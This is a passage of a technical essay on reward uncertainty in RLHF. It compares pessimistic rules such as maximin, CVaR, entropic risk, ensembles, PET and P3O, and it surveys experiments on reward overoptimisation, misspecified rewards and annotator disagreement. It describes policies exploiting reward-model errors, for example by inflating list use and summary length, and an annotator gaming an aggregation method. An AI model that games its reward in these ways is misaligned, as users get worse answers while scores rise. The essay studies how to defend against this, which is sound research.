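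### Over-caution and the rules in between

Maximin compares decisions only by their worst values. If Q were rated only 0.34 on every feature, maximin would still select it over P, whose worst value is 0.333, even though P averages 0.611 and is the worse answer under only 0.04% of the models in the triangle. Collecting more comparisons would help by removing extreme models, but an analyst who cannot do that may want a rule between the worst case and the average.

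Conditional value at risk averages a decision's value over a chosen share of the models, starting with the worst. With the models spread uniformly over the triangle and Q back at 0.55, it gives:

| Share of models averaged | Value of P | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the worst | 0.333 | Q |
| Worst 10% | 0.404 | Q |
| Worst 50% | 0.494 | Q |
| Worst 77% | 0.550 | Tie |
| All | 0.611 | P |

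Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, recommend a measure of this kind when a few models give extreme scores. Their main proposal is a smoother compromise called the entropic risk measure:

effective reward = −β log(average of exp(−r/β))

They derive it by imagining an adversary who can shift probability towards the models that give a response a low reward, but pays β times the KL divergence for doing so. If β is very large, the adversary can change nothing, and the result is the average reward. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst model, and the result is the minimum. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes

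effective reward = mean − variance/(2β)

Earlier work on ensembles subtracted a multiple of the variance, with a coefficient chosen by trial. Hahami and colleagues suggest taking this coefficient, β, from the KL penalty on the policy so that it needs no separate tuning, though they acknowledge that the two coefficients play different roles and need not be equal.

For P, the exact formula and the normal approximation agree only when β is fairly large:

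| β | Exact effective reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.592 | 0.591 |
| 0.1 | 0.534 | 0.511 |
| 0.01 | 0.397 | −0.392 |

The last figure is unjustified because it is far below 0.333, the lowest value any compatible model gives P. Hahami and colleagues find the same fault in an example with ten reward models. They still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because estimates of the distribution's finer details are too unreliable. With five models, even the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%.

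Unlike maximin and minimax regret, these compromises need a probability for each model, so, like the centroid, they depend on how the analyst describes the set. If the probabilities come from an ensemble, the compromises do not penalise errors that all its members share.

Pessimism also becomes stronger when a developer applies it to each response separately, as the entropic formula and the ensemble minimum do. The worst case for P can then come from one reward model and the worst case for S from another, although only one model can be true. P scores 0.333 and S scores 0.4, so the minimum favours Q, which scores 0.55. The mixture of P and S that earns 0.625 under every model appears to be worth only 0.375.

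## Experiments with averaged and pessimistic reward models

Researchers who optimise language models against several reward models usually score each response by the mean of the models' scores, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. They optimise a policy for this combined score, then use a separate judge to check whether the responses improved. If the combined score keeps rising while the judge's score falls, the policy is overoptimised.

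Most experiments optimise with either best-of-N selection or proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Best-of-N selection samples N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, so a larger N means stronger optimisation. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, normally with a KL penalty.

### Five reward models instead of one

In an early test, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to measure true quality. The same model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in one version of the data they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then trained five reward models on these comparisons, changing only the random seed. In most tests, each of these models had 44 million parameters. The policy had 1.4 billion.

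In best-of-N selection with N as high as 12,500, the ensembles raised the final true score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels. The mean led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not with either kind of label.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Over 3,000 steps without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then performed significantly worse.

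The mean of five networks roughly approximates the average over the compatible set, with each model weighted by how often training produces it. One network that badly overrates a response can still raise the mean. The minimum approximates maximin over only those five models, and the variance penalty falls between the mean and the minimum. With noisy labels, optimising the mean with PPO moved the policy towards responses on which the models disagreed. The variance among the five models grew about 2.5-fold, compared with about 20% under the variance penalty.

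Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and reached a less favourable conclusion. They built ensembles of five reward models, either pretrained separately or fine-tuned from a shared pretrained model. They then used the largest of these reward models to choose among up to 64 summaries of each Reddit post. Summaries chosen by the mean reward of a separately pretrained ensemble beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for one fine-tuned from a shared pretrained model and 85.3% for the average single model. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons judged the summaries.

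In these experiments, the minimum generally did worse than the alternatives, and the mean was usually the best rule or close to it. Conservative rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on the summarisation task. Under PPO, the judge's score sometimes fell while the training objective rose. This happened most with single models, often with fine-tuned ensembles and rarely with separately pretrained ones. Scores from a second judge, Google's PaLM 2, which was not trained on the comparison data, showed more of these declines, so the first judge probably shared some of the reward models' errors.

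### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also identified five undesirable behaviors that ensembles did not prevent. In the comparison data for the assistant task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists, but after training against an ensemble's mean, about half of the policy's replies were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the original. Policies trained to write factually consistent news summaries wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

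Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so taking the minimum would not have discouraged them either. Once the policy leaves the range of the data, the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble grows, the resulting policy converges to the optimal policy for the members' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

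WARM, which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the reward models' parameters instead of their scores, producing one network that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. It is another attempt at a central model, although averaging networks' parameters does not generally average their outputs. Hahami and colleagues point out that WARM also loses the spread of scores, which a pessimistic rule needs. Eisenstein and colleagues note that it combines only models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run, which is the less diverse kind of ensemble.

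### Mixing an ordinary score with the minimum

The minimum can be too cautious, so Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, combined it with an ordinary score:

objective = λ × (value under the nominal reward) + (1 − λ) × (value under the worst reward)

Their reward model has five output heads on one shared language model, and each head gives a score and a standard deviation. The score from the most confident head is the nominal reward, and the lowest score is the worst reward. The heads provide only five samples from the compatible set, all computed from the same features.

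Both the policy and the reward model started from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Yan and colleagues trained the reward model on two public preference datasets and ran PPO for 800 steps at six values of λ. They judged the policies by accuracy on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, which don't measure whether people prefer the responses.

| Steps | Average gain over nominal reward alone, λ = 0.4 | Average gain, λ = 0.6 |
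|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99% | 1.40% |
| 800 | 2.42% | 2.03% |

In a separate comparison, training on the minimum of the heads gave better results than training on the maximum on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Training on the mean gave results between the two, and did worse than the mixture with λ = 0.6 on most of the datasets where PPO made a real difference.

One of their control experiments suggests that some of the benefit of taking the minimum may come from learning less from a bad reward model. They replaced every head's score with random noise and trained for 200 steps. A constant reward did the least damage, a single random reward did the most, and the minimum of the random rewards was in between. The minimum of five independent standard normal scores has a standard deviation of about 0.67, compared with 1 for a single score, so it gives the policy a weaker signal to follow. A stronger KL penalty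 would have a similar effect.

### Training one reward model to be pessimistic

PET, short for pessimistic reward fine-tuning, needs no ensemble. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and adjust it to minimise

(value of best-of-N under r − value of a reference policy under r) + c × (Bradley–Terry loss of r)

The first part lowers the scores of whatever the reward model currently likes best. The second keeps the model consistent with the comparisons, and the constant c sets the balance. Each training step has three parts:

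1. Sample N responses to a prompt, usually 64, and keep the one with the highest score.
2. Work out how far its score exceeds that of a reference response.
3. Change the reward model to reduce this lead without fitting the comparisons much worse.

This is value-centric pessimism, like the offline method Chen and colleagues describe, but without a KL penalty. In principle, the search covers every reward the network can represent, far more than five samples. But gradient descent starts from the ordinary fit and may find only a nearby solution. It also corrects overrated responses only if they appear in the samples.

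Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1-billion-parameter models for both the policy and the reward. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compared the resulting summaries with ones written by people.

| Reward model used in PPO | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
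| PET | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

PET prevented a collapse even without a KL penalty. The policy reached a KL divergence of 114 from its starting point and still wrote reasonable summaries. The theoretical guarantee doesn't explain this, because it covers only best-of-N policies, and choosing the best of 64 responses gives a KL divergence of at most about 3.2.

PET also improved best-of-N selection, raising the win rate from 28.4% to 38.2% at N = 16 and from 34.2% to 36.8% at N = 128. The gain was largest at the smallest N, whereas it should have grown with N if PET mainly prevented overoptimisation. The ordinary reward model's win rate was also still rising at N = 128. PET therefore seems to have made the reward model better at ranking typical responses too.

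On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PET scored 98.3% for positive sentiment, compared with 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0% for direct preference optimisation. The same model labelled the training comparisons and judged the sentiment of the results.

### An adversary that keeps up with the policy

PET finishes adjusting the reward model before PPO begins. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that adjust the model while the policy learns. The first, P3O, uses a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one a person would prefer. The policy is trained to beat a running average of its own earlier versions, while the preference model is trained to favor the policy's responses less. The preference model is also penalized for departing from its original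 predictions on pairs of ordinary responses. The second method, PRPO, does the same with a reward model and the Bradley–Terry formula.

Like PET, both methods can in principle reach any model in the chosen family that fits the data well enough. They update one such model by gradient steps, so they aren't guaranteed to find the worst case over the whole set.

With preference models, the obvious pessimistic objective can favour responses that nobody has judged. Suppose people always prefer response A to B, and no one has compared either with C. A policy that always gives A could lose every time to an opponent that gives C. A policy that gives A and C equally often wins at least a quarter of the time, whatever people think of C. The pessimistic policy therefore gives an untested response half the time. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by restricting the opponent to responses that the data cover.

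The experiments compared P3O and PRPO with direct preference optimisation and REINFORCE (a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO) on two tasks. Reddit summarisation used a 770-million-parameter policy and 3-billion-parameter preference and reward models, while the assistant task used 8-billion-parameter models throughout. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was the judge. The settings for direct preference optimisation and REINFORCE were tuned for the best judged performance, which required a strong KL penalty. P3O and PRPO still did better than these two methods on both tasks, and P3O did better than PRPO.

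The exception was Nash-EMA, which also uses a preference model but without pessimism. On assistant replies, it did about as well as the pessimistic methods against the starting policy and beat them head-to-head. Its replies were about 40–50% longer than theirs, and more than half were lists. When Gupta and colleagues told the judge to value concision as well as helpfulness, P3O and PRPO won clearly. Whether pessimism helped here depends on how much a reader minds long answers, which a single automated judge can't determine.

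### Penalising unfamiliar responses

A cheaper approach is to penalise responses that look unusual. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. It predicts badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error can serve as a penalty:

cautious score = reward − λ × prediction error

This approach treats unfamiliarity as a proxy for uncertainty instead of comparing compatible rewards, so it penalizes an unusual response even if every compatible model would rate it highly.

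Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 responses per question from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and scored them with one reward model. They judged performance by whether the answer was correct. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy at the best N, followed by accuracy at N = 512.

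| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On the two harder benchmarks, the best method picked the most typical response without using the reward model. This is stronger evidence that the reward model was bad on those questions than that the penalty measured the model's uncertainty well.

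Part of the effect may also come from formatting. In one example, a long wrong answer without the required final line ranked first of 1,000 under the reward model and 996th with the penalty. The choice of features mattered too. Predicting a random network's features instead of the reward model's gave at most 74.9% on GSM8K at N = 512. More complex predictors matched the features more closely but did slightly worse, because they also predicted unusual responses well.

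*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea during reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues train a reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences, then penalise responses whose remaining features are far from those of ordinary responses. The distance accounts for how much ordinary responses vary in each direction, much as Zhu and colleagues' penalty does for comparisons. Miao and colleagues prove that their penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective within that feature space, and adding it to their reward model improved results as judged by GPT-4. The penalty would not detect an error in the features themselves, nor would an ensemble with shared features.

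### When a new candidate changes the choice

A pessimistic rule's choice also depends on which options it is given. Sayah Varg, Ostadmohammadi and colleagues studied this in *Candidate-Set Sensitivity of Proximal Pessimistic Policy Selection* (November 2026), using logged decision data, mostly simulated, rather than language models. A hidden factor influences both the logged actions and their results, and they deliberately made the data too weak to correct for it fully. The usual guarantees for pessimism therefore don't apply, and the paper describes its penalties as heuristic.

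At first, the selector chose among six fixed policies. As the number of logged sequences grew from 2,000 to 128,000, the average regret of the pessimistic choice rose from 0.095 to 0.180, while regret from choosing by the plain estimate fell from 0.089 to zero. The selector then got a seventh candidate, a clone that imitates the logged behaviour.

| Simulated setting, 128,000 sequences | Pessimistic, six policies | Pessimistic, clone added | Plain estimate, clone added |
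|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 0.181 | 0.036 | 0.00002 |
| Five new environments | 0.261 | 0.040 | 0.033 |
| Five new environments, rewards reversed | 0.137 | 0.269 | 0.166 |

In the first two rows, the logged action was usually the better one, so imitating it was a good choice. Reversing the rewards made imitation a poor choice, and adding the clone then increased regret in four of the five environments and left it unchanged in the fifth. The average increase is uncertain because there were only five environments.

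Adding a candidate can make the pessimistic rule choose worse even when its lower bounds are correct. Suppose one candidate is worth 0.8 but has a lower bound of only 0.1, and a new candidate is worth 0.3 with a lower bound of 0.2. The rule switches to the new candidate, and the value of its choice falls by 0.5. The same can happen in best-of-N selection, because raising N adds candidates, but the regrets in the table are specific to these simulations.

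### Pessimism against a well-tuned KL penalty

Many of the largest gains are measured against a reward model that has no protection. Without a KL penalty, PET raised the win rate from 7.2% to 40.8%, but its lead over ordinary PPO with a KL penalty was only 0.6 percentage points. Even with 5,000 test posts, the sampling error in that difference would be about one percentage point. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred PET's summaries to those of the other methods between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time, depending on the method.

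In best-of-N selection, the equivalent of tuning the KL penalty is choosing a good N. On GSM8K, the reward model with Yu and colleagues' penalty scored 81.1% at N = 512, above the 79.3% that the reward model alone reached at its best N. On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, it scored 10.1% and 11.0%, below the reward model alone at its best N (11.5% and 17.3%). But finding the best N requires questions with known answers, which a developer may not have.

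Other experiments give better evidence that the gains can remain in a fair comparison. Gupta and colleagues tuned their baselines and still found an advantage in most cases. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies at several KL strengths, and ensembles of separately pretrained reward models gave more true reward at the same distance from the starting policy. Coste and colleagues found that the minimum and the variance penalty matched or beat the average single reward model at every KL strength they tried. The policies whose size these studies report have at most 8 billion parameters.

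There is also a theoretical reason to expect some advantage. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty limits the damage from a bad reward but doesn't correct the reward. It also cites recent large training runs that drop the penalty. One of those runs used rule-based rewards, so its success doesn't show that a learned reward model would be safe without the penalty.

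When optimisation is weak, there is less overoptimisation to prevent, so caution could reduce quality with little benefit. If optimisation is weak because of a strong KL penalty, the loss should be small, since Hahami and colleagues' formula then gives almost the mean reward. The experimental results are mixed. PET improved results at N = 16, so a pessimistic reward model can help even when optimisation is weak. But in Yan and colleagues' experiments, training on the minimum made slower early progress than training on the maximum on some benchmarks. Adding a KL penalty to PET also cut its win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%. In a small simulation by Gupta and colleagues with three possible responses, pessimism helped when the rarely sampled response was bad, but ordinary methods could do better when that response was the best, because even a few comparisons were enough to reveal its value.

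## Where the analogy fails

Decision analysts developed their selection rules for problems with a short list of options, a few named criteria and a person who could answer questions. Training a language model on a reward model seldom meets these conditions, and each unmet condition affects a different part of the comparison.

### Scoring a list and searching for a maximum

An analyst scores a fixed list of options, so the model's errors matter only if they affect an option on that list. A policy can produce an enormous number of responses, and training moves it towards those that score highest, including ones the reward model overrates.

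Suppose every option is equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected error in the top score grows with the number of options:

| Options searched | Expected overrating of the top-scoring option |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.39 |

Overrating does harm when raising the score uses up something the reward model omits. It is not always harmful, because better options may also tend to score higher, and a longer search can find them.

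Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A robot changes a world with several attributes that a person values, but its reward includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the robot can eventually improve one attribute only by reducing another. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could still reduce it to increase a rewarded attribute. They also prove that any fixed incomplete reward can leave the person arbitrarily badly off. This requires that the omitted attributes can fall far enough and that, for any level of utility, the feasible states reaching it form a closed and bounded set.

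Their example is a recommender system with four valued attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, and the reward counts only the first two attributes. If no attribute can fall below zero, the state that maximizes this reward has about 7.1 on each of the first two and zero on the others, for a total of 14.1. A state with 5 on all four would total 20.

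A selection rule can produce an incomplete reward even when the analyst has listed every criterion. UTAMP1 gave brevity no weight in the triangle, for example. The analytic centre and the centroid gave every listed feature some weight, but they can't weight a feature that nobody listed.

Decision analysts sometimes search very large sets of options. Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe multiobjective optimisation, where constraints define the options implicitly. Some of its methods alternate between searching and asking the person to judge the options just found. The equivalent in RLHF is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person who keeps revising the reward gains from the robot's work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that, in practice, repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback slows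 overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

### A feature the comparisons never varied

Suppose the assistant can also send emails on the person's behalf. None of the compared answers involved emails, so the comparisons don't constrain the weight u on each email sent. The analyst allows any u from −1 to 1, and the other three weights still add up to 1.

A new answer, T, is as accurate and as unclear as P. It is slightly shorter, and it sends three emails. Its ratings are (1, 0, 0.1; 3), so its value is

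w₁ + 0.1w₃ + 3u

The centroid and the analytic centre both set u to 0, because the limits on u are symmetric. T then scores 0.622 and P scores 0.611, so the assistant sends three emails for a small gain in brevity. T's true value could be anywhere from −2.63 to 4.

The largest-ball rule doesn't determine u. The ball's radius is 0.15, so its center can be anywhere between u = −0.85 and u = 0.85. UTAMP1 allows any u in the range, and gradient descent without weight decay leaves u at its initial value.

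| Answer | Value at the centroid | Worst value | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.611 | 0.333 | 3.03 |
| Q | 0.550 | 0.550 | 3.45 |
| T | 0.622 | −2.63 | 3.18 |

The centroid picks T, maximin picks Q and minimax regret picks P. The centroid's choice is right by its own standard, since T has the highest average. But T beats P under only 50.2% of the models, and the uncertainty about emails gives T's value a standard deviation of about 1.7. Optimisation makes the problem worse, because if noise in the data moved the fitted u from 0 to 0.01, an answer that sent 100 emails would gain one point, which is more than P's total score.

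Maximin rejects T because emails might be bad, and would do so even if they were good. If u were really 1, T would be worth at least 3.37, but the assistant would still give Q, which is worth 0.55.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studied this problem with a robot crossing a grid. The designer writes a reward function for dirt, grass and a target but forgets that there might be lava. The robot treats this function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training environment. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot remains uncertain about that weight. It samples several possible rewards and plans for the worst of them.

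On test maps where about 5% of the cells were lava, this robot avoided lava much more reliably than one that took the designed reward literally. In some tests it had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each cell. It did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. Taking the worst sampled reward separately at each step worked better than using one worst reward for the whole route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest this is because each type of terrain then needs only one sample that penalises it. They acknowledge that the same caution would keep the robot away from "a giant pot of gold", and expect a better solution to depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions.

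One question is enough in the email example. If the person prefers P to T, u must be below about zero, and T's average value drops to about −0.88. Zhu and colleagues propose finding such questions by comparing the two options whose feature difference the existing data cover least. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines questions with cautious planning. Its agent receives new environments in batches, asks about each one for a fixed number of rounds, and avoids uncertain rewards in the meantime. The agent adapted quickly when new features appeared.

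Sampling fresh responses can help even if nobody labels them. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that methods which learn only from a fixed set of comparisons, such as direct preference optimisation, need data covering all the relevant responses to be sure of finding the best policy. Online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. The paper's method uses unlabelled responses from the current policy to keep it close to the starting policy. This can stop the assistant from drifting into sending emails, though it gives no information about whether the person would like those emails.

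### Networks have no obvious centre

Hüllermeier and Słowiński write that analysts in decision aiding build a family of criteria for a particular decision maker, and that each criterion has a preferred direction. An analyst can require, for example, that a lower fare never makes a journey worse. Machine-learning features are often generic, such as the pixels of an image, and a deep network constructs its own higher-level features from them. Nobody can say in advance whether more of a given hidden feature is good or bad.

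The parameters that fit the comparisons also need not form a convex set. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input x by a and then by b:

r(x) = a × b × x

If the person prefers the answer with more x, the product ab must be positive. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit that preference and give identical scores. Their average, (0, 0), gives every answer a score of zero.

Averaging the networks' scores avoids this problem, but for larger networks the average can lie outside the original family, because a single network of the same size may not be able to compute it.

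The tiny network also shows why a largest ball means little here. At (1, 1), the parameters can move by up to 1 in any direction before the product stops being positive. At (100, 0.01), they can move by only 0.01, although the two settings define the same reward function.

Machine-learning researchers encountered this problem when they tried to explain why networks generalise. One idea was that good solutions are "flat", meaning that small changes in the parameters barely affect the loss. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) shows that rewriting a network's parameters can make the same function look arbitrarily flat or sharp. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* that rewriting the parameters can also change which setting is most probable under a probability density. They show that these inconsistencies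 disappear if researchers state how they measure distance between parameter settings and convert that measure whenever they rewrite the parameters. The centre then no longer depends on how the parameters are written, but researchers still have to choose the measure.

A sensible measure would compare rewards by the behaviour they favour. Ellis and colleagues use several measures of this kind, including one that compares how two rewards rank a set of trajectories. This measure treats (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) as identical. Its results depend on the set of trajectories, so the set should represent the situations in which the agent will act.

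A simpler repair is to freeze the network's features and fit a linear reward on top. Zhu and colleagues assume this in their theory, though InstructGPT's training also updated the features. Freezing the features restores the convex set, the linear programs and the simple penalty for poorly covered features. But it doesn't determine which weights should be positive, so training could still penalise brevity, as gradient descent did in the triangle.

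A language model's final layer also has thousands of features instead of three. For the same number of comparisons, the size of Zhu and colleagues' confidence region grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, so it is more than 20 times as large with 4,096 features as with three. Recombining the features, for example by replacing two of them with their sum and difference, can also move the largest-ball centre, even though the available reward functions stay the same.

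### When the true reward is outside the family

All the rules assume that some model in the family describes the person well. Suppose the person would never read an answer that is both impossible to follow and far too long, but otherwise values answers by a weighted sum. P has both faults, so it is worth nothing to them. None of the compared answers had both, so the linear models in the triangle fit the comparisons perfectly. Yet they all give P a value of at least 0.333.

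The lower limit that maximin relies on is therefore wrong. Maximin still picks Q at 0.55, but if Q were rated 0.3 on every feature, even maximin would give the person an answer they wouldn't read. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation. If their robot recorded terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward could represent what the designer wanted, and planning for the worst linear reward would offer little protection.

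The analyst could respond by using a richer family, here one with a term for answers with both faults. Hüllermeier and Słowiński observe that machine learning often makes weak assumptions about the form of the model and compensates with large amounts of data. But the comparisons never varied the added term, so its weight would be as unconstrained as the weight on emails. The richer family thus replaces a misspecification problem with a coverage problem, which is still an improvement because a pessimistic rule can account for an uncertain weight but not for a missing term.

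The same distinction matters when two features are correlated in the comparisons but not later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave their robot two sensors whose terrain readings matched during training. On the test maps, one sensor classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. The robot's set of candidate rewards included some based on each sensor, so when it planned for the worst case, it went to a target that both sensors classified correctly.

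If every reward model in the family rewards the same misleading feature, the models will not disagree about it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a learned reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature that happened to earn approval in the preference data. When the relationship between the two changes, optimisation can favour unacceptable outputs that have a lot of the spurious feature. In the paper's simple example, RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward predicted preferences well in training.

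### Preferences that form during the analysis

An analyst has another safeguard against a wrong model, because the person sees what it recommends. Someone who saw P at the top of the list would object, and, as with the traveller, the objection might express a newly formed preference. The choice of a central model is therefore provisional, and a poor choice may require only another round of questions.

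Hüllermeier and Słowiński conclude that comparing the two fields experimentally would be meaningless, because there is no objective truth to recover and nobody can measure how much a decision maker has learned. If they are right, this also limits what the simulations by Wójcik and colleagues can establish, because those simulations assume hidden value functions that exist before the first question. The simulations still show how well each rule uses a fixed set of answers, which is what a developer with a fixed dataset needs to know.

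Hüllermeier and Słowiński also note that machine learning is increasingly used to prescribe decisions instead of predicting facts, which makes the contrast between the fields less sharp. Tomorrow's weather will happen whatever the forecast, but there may be no "true" decision to predict. A reward model that guides a policy is closer to prescribing decisions, even though developers usually train and test it as a predictor.

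Logged comparisons contain no reaction to the model that a developer fits to them. Active querying, in which the learner chooses new questions as it goes, restores some of the exchange. One method that Ellis and colleagues discuss, by Nils Wilde and others, works much as an analyst might:

1. Take two plausible reward functions.
2. Find the best trajectory under each.
3. Choose the pair of functions for which mistaking one for the other would cost most, weighted by how plausible they are.
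4. Ask the person to compare the two trajectories.

In the triangle, with only P and Q available, the person compares P and Q under this method. Its drawback is that it must find the best trajectory for every reward function it considers.

Ellis and colleagues avoid that drawback. For each possible question, they estimate how alike the remaining plausible rewards would be after each answer, using a measure the designer chooses. They then ask the question they expect to leave those rewards most alike. The designer can base the measure on real-world trajectories even if people answer questions about a simulator. Their method improved transfer to new settings by up to 85% compared with trying to determine every weight.

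Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, choose questions from trajectories that someone has already recorded. They train several reward functions and estimate the value of each trajectory under each one. They then look for the pair of trajectories on which two value estimates differ most about the gap:

|(Vᵢ(τ₁) − Vⱼ(τ₁)) − (Vᵢ(τ₂) − Vⱼ(τ₂))|

For two models that differ only in whether u is −1 or 1, this quantity is 6 for P and T and zero for P and Q, so the method would select the question about T. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks, it performed well with as few as ten questions. To limit overoptimisation, Yang and colleagues also discount future rewards more heavily where the value estimates vary most. But the method can select only questions about what is in the recordings, so it will never select one about emails if no recorded answer sends an email.

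Active querying also usually treats every answer as evidence about one fixed reward. Suppose the question about emails makes the person realise they care less about brevity than they thought. An analyst would let them withdraw an earlier answer, but the update rule that Ellis and colleagues use would keep counting it and treat the conflict as noise.

### When annotators disagree

When the data come from several annotators, the compatible set can hide a conflict between them. Suppose Ann weights accuracy, clarity and brevity at (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), and Ben weights them at (0.4, 0.33, 0.27). They give the same answers to the two original questions, so the data show no disagreement. But Ann prefers P because it is worth 0.8 to her, while Ben prefers Q because P is worth only 0.4 to him.

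If the weights belonged to one uncertain person, asking that person about P and Q would settle the choice. Ann and Ben would give conflicting answers, so someone has to decide how to resolve the conflict. Averaging their weights gives P a score of 0.6 and favours Ann, while maximin favours Ben. Choosing between the rules therefore requires a judgement about fairness as well as about uncertainty.

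Ordinary reward-model training also takes a side. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that fitting one reward to pooled comparisons averages the groups' preferences in proportion to their share of the data. They tested this with two groups of simulated users, with GPT-4 making the choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
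|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

At 2:1 the reward model was already slightly worse than a coin toss at predicting the minority's choices.

MaxMin-RLHF first sorts users into groups by assigning each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refitting each model to its own users, and repeating. It then trains one policy, using each update to try to improve results for the group whose value is currently lowest. On three datasets, the policy beat the starting model in 55.6% to 60.0% of comparisons, judged by the standards of the group that was the minority in a 10:1 data mixture. A policy trained with a single reward model fit to that mixture won 45.0% to 46.0%.

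The margin may come partly from more balanced data, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe the grouping step with evenly split users. The margin over a single reward model trained on a 1:1 mixture was only 2 to 8 percentage points, and the sampling error in each win rate is about 7 points with 50 test prompts.

This version of maximin also has a different justification. Every group's reward is real, so the rule protects people who actually exist, whereas at most one candidate model is true when the uncertainty is about one person's reward. But a group can still appear worst off just because of an arbitrary constant in its reward model.

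Decision analysts can keep the disagreement visible. Kadziński, Greco and Słowiński (2011), in *Selection of a Representative Value Function for Robust Ordinal Regression*, work out each person's necessary and possible preferences separately, then check whether each preference holds for everyone or for at least one person. The preference for Q over R is necessary for both Ann and Ben. If each has answered enough questions, the preference for P over Q is necessary for Ann and the reverse is necessary for Ben.

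From these results they derive one value function for the group, as an explicit compromise. The function has wide gaps where a preference is necessary for everyone. Where people conflict, the gap depends on how many of them support each side. They suggest pooling everyone's judgements when each person knows only a small, separate part of a long list. RLHF data may resemble this case, because annotators often label different prompts. Pooling combines their knowledge, but it also averages any differences in what they value.

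These methods assume that annotators answer honestly. An annotator who knows how a developer will combine the answers may gain by exaggerating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that MaxMin-RLHF is open to such manipulation. It also studies a pessimistic method that maximises average welfare, where one annotator can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

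Suppose five annotators are indifferent to emails, but one of them wants to promote T and claims that each email is worth 1. The average weight on emails becomes 0.2, which adds 0.6 to T's score. The median weight stays at 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues build their method on this property of medians:

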